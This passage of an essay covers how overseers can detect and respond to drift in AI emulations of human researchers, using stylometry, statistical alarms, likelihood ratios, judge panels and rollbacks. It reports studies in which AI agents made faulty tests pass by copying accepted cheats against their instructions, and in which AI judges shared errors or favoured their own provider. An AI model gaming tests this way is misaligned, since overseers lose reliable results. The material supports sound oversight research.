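Researchers also adopt methods because the people around them use them, and AI agents do the same. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to satisfy particular tests, and told agents that couldn't finish the task to stop and explain why. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

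When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' code, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission accepted or rejected. In these teams, 94 percent of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats helped less than one would hope. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated.

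The agents cheated without needing an argument for it, though their reasoning often mentioned the label, as in "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable." Vaid offers two explanations, that the label acted as permission and that the file showed agents how to pass a test that honest code could not pass. The differences between labels support the first, and the agents' copying of rejected cheats fits the second.

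The habit of cheating lasted as long as the conversation. On a new problem that started from an empty file, 70 percent of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Models also differed, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

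These agents had no persona to keep, and their tasks were all programming problems with the same kind of flaw. But an emulated researcher who shares files with other agents is exposed to the same influence, and may have simply copied its new method from a colleague's folder. The overseer can rerun the weeks before the switch without the colleague's examples, or give the emulation's notes to a fresh instance and see whether it uses the new method too. Copying is not drift in itself. Ines may have adopted her plotting software from a colleague without thinking about it, but she would not have copied a trick that her own instructions ruled out.

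### Research taste

Taste is what a researcher finds worth doing, and it includes a sense of when a result is finished. In the study by Miao and colleagues, two agents got nearly the same negative estimate. The one with the anti-immigration persona accepted it as a finding, while the other suspected that differences between countries had distorted it and added more adjustments. Neither reaction is a mistake, and Ines would tend towards one of them.

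The overseer can test research taste by comparing the emulation's choices with Ines's. Ines reads 60 pairs of short project proposals and picks the one in each pair that she would rather work on. Suppose she makes the same choice on 51 of them when asked again a month later. The emulation matches her on 47 in April, but on only 34 of a new set of 60 in June. The control matches her on 33 both times, and guessing would give 30. The emulation's drop of 13 is about two and a half times the typical chance variation, and leaves it level with the control. The proposals should come from outside the project's subject, where three months of experiments would give Ines little reason to change her preferences.

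### How stylometry works

Style is easier to measure than taste. Stylometry attributes texts to authors by counting habits that writers barely notice, such as how often they use "of" or "but". One classic measure, Burrows's Delta (surveyed in Wang, 2026, *Authorship identification under domain shift*), takes the rate of each common word in a text, subtracts the average rate for a group of writers, and divides by the group's standard deviation, so that rare and frequent words count equally. Delta is the average difference between two texts on this scale. Here is an invented example with three words, in uses per 1,000 words, though real analyses use many more words.

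| Word | Group average | Standard deviation | Ines | Emulation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| but | 4 | 1 | 6 | 5.5 | 3 |
| which | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| of | 30 | 4 | 28 | 32 | 34 |

For "but", Ines is 2 standard deviations above the average and the emulation is 1.5 above, a difference of 0.5. The differences for the other two words are 0.5 and 1.0, so Delta is 2.0 / 3, or 0.67. Delta between Ines and the control, the bare model, is (3 + 1.5 + 1.5) / 3 = 2.0. By this measure, the emulation writes much more like her than the bare model does.

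### What moves with topic, and what moves with time

Some common words vary with the topic, although they are supposed to be independent of it. Wang reports a study of two Greek journalists who both wrote about culture and politics. Four of ten frequent function words (grammatical words such as "and" or "the") changed with the topic, as did vocabulary richness and the frequencies of individual letters. Sentence length was also unreliable, since the journalist with the longer sentences on one topic had the shorter ones on the other. When the researchers kept only 22 measures that were neutral between the topics, a program could no longer tell culture from politics, but it still named the right author 93 percent of the time, down from 96.

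So part of a writer's style does survive a change of subject, but the overseer has to find out which part by comparing texts Ines wrote on different subjects. Ready-made authorship verification tools can fail when the subject changes. Halvani, Winter and Graner (2019), in *Assessing the Applicability of Authorship Verification Methods*, tested 12 of them on Reddit posts where the pairs by one person were on different topics and the pairs by two people were on the same topic. The best scored 0.53, about the same as guessing.

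The kind of document matters at least as much. In another study that Wang describes, 21 students each wrote on six topics in six genres. A program identified the writers 94 percent of the time on a topic it hadn't seen, and 82 percent of the time in a genre it hadn't seen. Yadav, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent yet Contextual*, modelled the style of 40,000 authors and found that a single style best described only 21 percent of them. Most had two to four. An emulation's lab notes should therefore be compared with Ines's lab notes, and never with her papers.

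Style also changes with age. Wang describes a study by Cafiero and colleagues of six nineteenth-century French novelists, in which a program's average confidence that two books had the same author fell from 0.95 for books published within a year of each other to 0.81 for books published fifteen years apart. Scientists remain recognisable over similar periods. Halvani and colleagues collected two texts by each of 40 researchers, written 15.6 years apart on average, and the best method for checking authorship was right in 38 of 48 test cases. In one method they could inspect, the most helpful clues were connecting words such as "hence", "therefore" and "moreover".

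*When Writing Style Drifts* (Kiefer, Balthes and colleagues, 2026) tested how well the same author could be recognised in German online writing across gaps of up to ten years. For reviews, the score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.90 for texts written within a year of each other to 0.69 for texts nine or ten years apart. Much of that drop came by the second year, so style does change early, but a marked change within three months, in the same kind of document, would be unusual for Ines.

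### Early and late turns

In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) applied a similar check to simulated people. They used recordings of public meetings to emulate appeal judges in Washington, school board members in Virginia and councillors in New Zealand, and had the emulations hold whole meetings. Some emulations were models given only a prompt, and others were models trained further on the transcripts. One set of classifiers judged whether each remark could plausibly have come from its supposed speaker, and another classifier picked the speaker from the whole group. Merrill and Srivastava compared the first tenth of each meeting with the last tenth.

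Further training reduced the average change in attribution between the two from 0.128 to 0.080. Surprisingly, the trained speakers were often easier to recognise at the end than at the beginning, though not with every model. Merrill and Srivastava suggest that training had taught the models to continue a conversation already under way, so the start of a meeting was unfamiliar to them and later turns looked more like their training examples.

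This seems to conflict with the fading of HAL 9000 and the other fictional characters, but those characters were prompted, and they faded fastest during practical tasks. The simulated councillors spent their time doing what their training data contained. They also saw only the latest 1,024 tokens, a few minutes of talk, so the experiment doesn't test how a style holds up as months of material accumulate. An emulation of Ines trained on her papers might likewise sound most like her while writing papers and lose her voice between them.

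Even the trained speakers sounded more like school board members in general than like the particular members they were emulating. Depending on the model, 51 to 61 percent of their remarks passed as the right person's, but the second classifier identified the right speaker for only 20 to 33 percent.

### What a change of style says about judgement

Suppose the emulation's reports have changed by June in one of two ways. The counts are invented, and those in the first three rows are per 1,000 words.

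| | April | June, new subject | June, old subject | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "probe", "detector", "lie" | 14 | 2 | 13 | 12 |
| "but", "though" | 9 | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |
| "therefore", "hence" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Results followed by an objection | 6 in 10 | 6 in 10 | 2 in 10 | 2 in 10 |

In the second column, the project has moved from lie detectors to sabotage. An embedding or a simple word count would show a large change in vocabulary, but the emulation still qualifies its claims and argues against its own results as it did in April. The third column is the case to investigate. There the emulation still writes about lie detectors in the right words, so a reader skimming for the subject would notice nothing, but it now constructs its sentences and arguments the way the control does.

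The last row deserves the most weight because it comes close to measuring judgement. An emulation that no longer raises objections to its results may also have stopped looking for them. A change in connecting words is only a symptom, and it can happen for ordinary reasons, such as a new report template. An emulation can also lose its judgement while keeping its style, as it would if it were trained on Ines's prose but had adopted the model's opinions without anyone noticing.

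A rough calculation suggests how much weight to give style in the narrow sense. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the emulation's judgement has drifted, and that common words shift towards the control in 60 percent of projects where judgement has drifted and 30 percent of those where it hasn't. These rates are guesses, but under them a shift raises the chance of drift from 20 to 33 percent, and no shift lowers it to about 13. A shift is therefore a reason to look harder at the emulation's decisions, and no shift is a reason to look a little less hard, but neither comes near to settling whether its judgement has drifted.

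The signal is also easy to destroy. If an overseer notices the change and tells the emulation to write more like Ines, it will probably be using "but" the way she did by the next report, without any change in its underlying judgement.

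## Reaching a verdict and acting on it

Tomas, another invented researcher, works on interpretability and has built his career on sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's internal activity into a dictionary of concepts. In January his laboratory starts an emulation of him to build dictionaries that reveal when a model is deceiving its user. In week 17, the emulation deletes the next three dictionary experiments from its plan and writes that simple probes will be enough. Its probability that a dictionary would beat a probe at detecting deception within a year has fallen from 0.60 in January to 0.20. (All figures are illustrative.) Somebody has to decide whether the emulation should continue.

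### Setting the alarm

An overseer would easily notice an emulation dropping the approach it was built to pursue, but needs a threshold to notice subtler changes. Suppose the overseer asks the emulation the same 200 questions every week and investigates any answer that has moved too far from its January baseline, with the threshold set so that noise alone would push an answer past it 5 percent of the time. Even with no drift, about 10 answers will cross the threshold each week. By week 17 that makes about 170 false alarms, and the overseer will long since have stopped investigating them properly.

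If the emulation's answers vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed for the baseline, the 5 percent line lies about 6 points from the starting answer. Moving the line to 11 points would cut false alarms to about one in twenty weeks, but a real shift of 8 points would then set off the alarm only 16 percent of the time in any one week, down from 76 percent. Asking ten copies and averaging their answers is better because it reduces the standard deviation to about 1 point. Nearly every alarm then marks a real change in the emulation, and the overseer can set the threshold at the size of change that would alter the emulation's work.

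A threshold that is too low makes monitoring pointless. Leins and colleagues set theirs at about one standard deviation of the first scores from uncorrected conversations. The alarm went off at a median of three to five out of five opportunities, depending on the type of correction, so it hardly distinguished moments that needed a correction from moments that didn't.

### One jump or many small moves

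Nightly snapshots show that Tomas's emulation still answered 0.56 at the start of week 15, but 0.24 three days later. In between, its best dictionary missed 31 of 40 planted deceptions, while a probe missed 4. Because the date and cause of the drop are recorded, the overseer can rerun those days without the cause and see whether the drop still occurs.

If the emulation had lost two or three points a week for sixteen weeks, no single week would have stood out. Factories have the same problem with machines that slip slightly out of adjustment. *XCHART Statement*, a page in the manual for SAS statistical software, recommends a cumulative-sum chart for shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. The chart adds up each week's departure from the baseline after subtracting a small allowance for noise. If an answer settles one standard deviation below its baseline and the allowance is half a standard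 deviation, the sum grows by about half a standard deviation a week and passes a limit of 5 standard deviations in about ten weeks. A chart that judged each week separately, with the usual limit of 3 standard deviations, would take 44 weeks on average to detect the same shift.

Steady movement in one direction is also suspicious in itself. Someone who expects to be less confident next month should be less confident now, so a rational reasoner should expect no change on average. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's belief before reasoning predicted which way the belief would move. It did for many models, prompts and subjects, and the models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned.

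If each weekly move were equally likely to go up or down, 14 or more falls in 16 weeks would happen about once in 480 times. That doesn't prove drift. A rational believer waiting for a discovery that never comes can lose a little confidence every week, because the small chance of a large rise balances the many small falls. Real people also change their minds slowly. The psychologists McDiarmid studied changed their beliefs too little after a failed replication, and someone like them might keep revising their view in the same direction for months as they absorbed the result. The overseer should check whether Tomas has changed his mind this way before.

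A recorded cause doesn't prove that a jump is legitimate either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) reports no sign that models clung to their starting beliefs, and suggests that the first new data overwrote most of those beliefs. An emulation that updated this way would lose most of Tomas's opinions in a single jump, right after a real result.

### The tests in order of cost

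Before judging the change, the overseer restarts ten copies of the emulation from Wednesday's snapshot to see whether they also drop the dictionaries. Nine do, so Thursday's decision was not a fluke, and the overseer goes on to the tests that can separate drift from a legitimate change. If only two or three had dropped them, the overseer could have let the emulation decide again.

| Test | Cost | Usual result if the change is legitimate | Common result if it is drift |
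|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with Tomas's sealed forecast | Minutes | Inside the limits he gave | Outside them |
| Ask questions unrelated to the project | Minutes | Answers unmoved | Answers closer to the persona-free control's |
| Rerun the weeks without the key result | Days of computing | The change disappears | Much of the change remains |
| Give Tomas the raw results | Half a day of his time, once only | He reaches a similar view | He doesn't |

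In January, Tomas wrote that if a probe clearly beat his best dictionary, he would go down to 0.25 and would be surprised to end outside 0.10 to 0.40. The emulation's 0.20 is within that range. Its answers to 2 of 40 unrelated questions have moved beyond the 5 percent line, which is the number expected by chance. When rerun, the emulation drops the dictionaries in 17 of 20 runs with the week 15 result and in 3 of 20 without it.

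Doctors often use a cheap test to decide who gets an expensive one. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) point out in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* that patients whom the cheap test misses never get the better one. If the overseer stopped once the forecast matched, they would miss drifted emulations in the same way, because some of these will match it too.

To combine the results, the overseer asks how much likelier each one is if the change is legitimate than if it is drift. This figure is the likelihood ratio. Suppose 60 percent of faithful emulations would match the forecast and 30 percent of drifted ones would, which gives a ratio of 2. Suppose also that the change would disappear in the rerun for 70 percent of faithful emulations and 20 percent of drifted ones, which gives 3.5. Starting from even odds, the overseer multiplies:

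1 × 2 × 3.5 = 7 to 1, or 7/8 = 87.5 percent that the change is legitimate.

Forensic scientists use the same ratios but leave out the starting odds, because these strongly affect the conclusion and are partly a matter of opinion. *Honey authenticity* (Walker, Cowen and colleagues, 2022), an article about detecting adulterated honey, gives the usual scale for putting the ratios into words, on which a ratio of up to 10 is only weak or limited support. The 87.5 percent therefore depends heavily on the even starting odds, which are a guess. After twenty investigations, the overseer can base the starting odds on the record instead. If 6 of the 20 changes turned out to be drift, the odds of a legitimate change start at 7 to 3 and end at about 16 to 1.

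### Tests that catch the same fault

The calculation so far leaves out the unrelated questions. An overseer who assigned them a ratio of 2 and multiplied again would get 14 to 1, which is too high because the questions and the rerun mostly detect the same fault. Suppose 100 faithful and 100 drifted emulations have reached this point. In 80 of the drifted ones the persona is wearing off, and the other 20 are still in character but have overreacted to a real result. The table shows how many would pass each test.

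| | Faithful (100) | Overreacted (20) | Persona wearing off (80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers unmoved | 80 | 16 | 24 |
| Change disappears in the rerun | 70 | 14 | 6 |
| Passes both | 56 | 11.2 | 1.8 |

Of the emulations that pass both tests, 56 are faithful and 13 have drifted, a ratio of 4.3. Multiplying the tests' separate ratios, 80/40 = 2 and 70/20 = 3.5, would give 7. That is too high because the rerun has already removed most of the emulations that the unrelated questions would have caught, and the ones that overreacted pass either test as easily as the faithful ones do. If the forecast catches both kinds of drift equally often, its ratio of 2 brings the total to 8.6 to 1.

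Overseers will rarely know how drifted emulations divide into kinds, so they can't do this calculation in practice. A simpler rule is to count only one of any two findings that depend on each other. Counting the rerun and leaving out the unrelated questions gives 7 to 1 again. That is slightly too cautious here, but much closer to 8.6 than 14 is.

### What each mistake costs

At 7 to 1 it seems obvious to accept the change, but the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If the emulation has drifted and nobody notices, the laboratory may spend the rest of the year on work that it wrongly attributes to Tomas's judgement. Rolling back a faithful emulation wastes a couple of weeks. Suppose the first mistake costs 10 and the second costs 1. The expected costs are

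- accepting the change: 0.125 × 10 = 1.25
- rolling back: 0.875 × 1 = 0.875

so rolling back is cheaper, although the change is probably legitimate. With these costs, accepting becomes the cheaper choice only when the odds are better than 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. The overseer who multiplied the overlapping tests and got 14 to 1 would have accepted the change by mistake.

Whether to accept the change of mind depends on what the laboratory uses the emulation for. If it only suggests ideas that people check before acting on them, missing drift might mean a loss of 4. The expected loss from accepting would then be 0.5, and the same evidence would justify accepting.

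Overseers should write these harms down before any alarm goes off, because people judge them badly by intuition. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of how probable tuberculosis must be before a doctor should start treatment without a definite diagnosis. Calculations from the harms of the disease and of the drugs put the threshold at about 2 to 3 percent, but most doctors said they wouldn't treat below 20 to 50 percent. One explanation de Rooij and colleagues discuss is that doctors regret harm they cause more than harm they fail to prevent. An overseer might hesitate to roll back an emulated researcher for the same reason.

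There is also a third option, which is to hold the decision and run another test. Suppose Tomas would reach a similar view in 80 percent of cases where the emulation is faithful and 30 percent where it has drifted. If the overseer asks him, accepts the change when he agrees and rolls back when he doesn't, the expected cost is

0.125 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.875 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.375 + 0.175 = 0.55.

That is 0.325 less than rolling back immediately, so asking him is worthwhile if the loss from asking is less than about a third of the loss from a needless rollback. By the method de Rooij and colleagues describe, this test can change the decision only when the probability of drift is between about 3 and 21 percent. Below that range the overseer should accept the change whatever Tomas would say, and above it they should roll back. Near either end of the range, the test may not be worth running.

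### Who can judge

Asking a panel of the emulation's own copies would be quicker, but the copies may share the fault. Clymer wrote that if a population of AI researchers were all copies of one another, a single idea, such as a bit of philosophy, could spread through them like a virus and change their values, and none would be different enough to object.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much a panel's agreement is worth. They had AI judges pick the better of two answers where the correct choice was known, and calculated how strongly the judges' errors correlated. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries about as much evidence as

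n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Their main panel of ten had a correlation of 0.21, and was therefore worth about 3.5. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, and adding the second one to the panel raised its worth by only 0.11. Copies of Tomas's emulation share their weights, prompt and notes, so their correlation is probably much higher. If it were 0.8, ten of them would be worth 1.2.

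Judges from other companies help less than one would expect. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but all three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, so the panel was equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. Adding weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised that figure from 1.9 to 3.8, but the larger panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than the three-model panel's (91.5 against 93.3 percent). *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that AI judges mark a wrong answer as right when they would have made the same error, and overrate models from their own provider. A judge built on the same model as the emulation could easily approve a drift towards that model's own opinions.

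Judges can also pick up drift from what they read. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had models run a simulated stock portfolio for profit while messages urged them to invest in low-emission companies instead. Nearly all the recent models kept to the goal for 30 rounds. But some of them continued a weaker model's mistakes when they took over after it had given in, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the tests. These models are about a year old and were continuing the work rather than judging it. Still, it is safest to give judges the experimental results without the emulation's notes. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) makes this a design requirement, because content that misled the agent could also mislead whatever diagnoses it.

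Human judges don't share the model's faults, but they may be unable to follow the work. Clymer imagined AI agents finishing 10,000 four-hour tasks a day while a person presses the approve button without understanding any of it. For some purposes, he suggested having people read samples of the logs and ask whether the agents had considered a particular objection. This works well for checking one experiment. A colleague of Tomas's could find out within a day whether the dictionary and the probe in week 15 were trained on the same data. But sampling doesn't detect gradual drift well, because every page the colleague reads may look reasonable.

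Tomas is the best remaining judge. Most drifted emulations that pass the rerun have overreacted to a real result, which the overseer can detect by comparing their reaction with his. He reads the raw results before seeing any of the emulation's reasoning, writes down 0.28, and says that he would stop the dictionary work too. His agreement has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.3, or about 2.7, which raises the odds that the change is legitimate from 7 to 1 to about 19 to 1. Accepting the change now has an expected loss of 0.51, compared with 0.95 for rolling back, so the overseer accepts it.

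If Tomas had disagreed, the ratio would have been 0.2/0.7 and the odds would have fallen to 2 to 1. The expected loss would then have been 3.3 for accepting and 0.67 for rolling back.

### Choosing a response

Every response destroys some of the evidence that the overseer might need if the verdict turns out to be wrong.

| Response | When it fits | Evidence it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the change and update the reference description | The odds are better than the costs require | The old standard of comparison, so small errors can build up from one update to the next |
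| Rerun the stretch, keeping the evidence | The results are sound, but the emulation seems to have misread them | The emulation's path to the disputed view, if the rerun overwrites its notes |
| Restore an earlier snapshot | The change has no good cause, or the evidence itself is bad | Everything the emulation has learned since, and its present state |
| Consult the original | The odds are near the threshold and a mistake would be expensive | The original's independence on that question |

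Saving the current snapshot and the full log first prevents most of these losses. It can't make Tomas forget what he has read, so the overseer should consult him only after running the tests that don't need him.

After accepting the change, the overseer should write Tomas's 0.28 into the description instead of the emulation's 0.20. Otherwise the next check will compare the emulation with itself. The overseer should also keep the January description on file, because five accepted changes, each slightly too large, could add up to a researcher Tomas wouldn't recognise. Just repeating the January description to the emulation would have undone the change without settling whether it was legitimate.

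*ChronoMem* (2026) describes a system that saves a snapshot of an agent's whole memory at every change, so that the agent can go back to behaving as if later events had never happened. But the files it edited and the emails it sent remain unless someone restores those as well. An emulation sent back to week 14 may find a folder of probes it doesn't remember building and a colleague's reply to a message it doesn't remember sending.

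A complete restoration causes a different problem, because the emulation runs the same dictionary experiment, gets the same result and drops the approach again in week 17. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, tested whether it helps to keep some of what an agent has learned. Their system returns the agent to the latest saved state that doesn't contain the problem and gives it a summary of what the abandoned attempt showed. On simulated science experiments with DeepSeek-V3, agents succeeded 69.4 percent of the time with rollback alone, 70.5 percent with the summary alone and 76.8 percent with both.

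An emulation needs a stricter version of this, because a model wrote those summaries and may have added its own interpretation. "The dictionary missed 31 of 40" is a result that Tomas would also have seen. "Dictionaries don't work" may be the very conclusion in dispute, and a restored emulation that reads it would probably accept it. The overseer should give the restored emulation the measurements without the comments. If the change was a jump, the overseer should restore the snapshot from the night before. If the emulation drifted for months, every recent snapshot contains some of the drift, and the overseer may have to go back to January.

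### When rollbacks prevent learning

The example favours rolling back whenever there is much doubt, but an overseer who applies that rule at every alarm will eventually have an emulation that can't learn. At the rates assumed above, a faithful emulation matches the forecast 60 percent of the time, leaves the unrelated answers unchanged 80 percent, passes the rerun 70 percent and agrees with Tomas 80 percent. If these results were independent, it would pass all four tests only 27 percent of the time. An overseer who required all four would therefore reverse almost three in four legitimate changes and keep only those that nobody found surprising.

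Repeating a rollback until the emulation gives the wanted result is worse. If a faithful emulation would drop the dictionaries in 80 percent of runs, an overseer who restarts it each time it does so has an 89 percent chance of getting, within ten attempts, a run that keeps them. That run would match Tomas's January opinions best, but it would be the least typical of what the emulation concludes from the evidence, and Tomas himself would have dropped the dictionaries too.

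Yu and colleagues' results suggest that frequent rollbacks can also hurt ordinary performance. A rival method that rolled agents back about three times per task did worse on average than no rollback with two of the three models tested. Their own method, which rolled back about once per task, did better than no rollback with all three. The methods differed in other ways too, so this doesn't isolate the effect of frequency.

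The loss from a needless rollback therefore isn't fixed at 1. The first one wastes two weeks, but by the fifth the emulation has also been kept in January for most of the year, and the overseer learns nothing from it. A sensible rule is to allow one rollback for each disputed change. If the emulation reaches the same conclusion again from the same evidence, the overseer should stop restarting it and ask Tomas.
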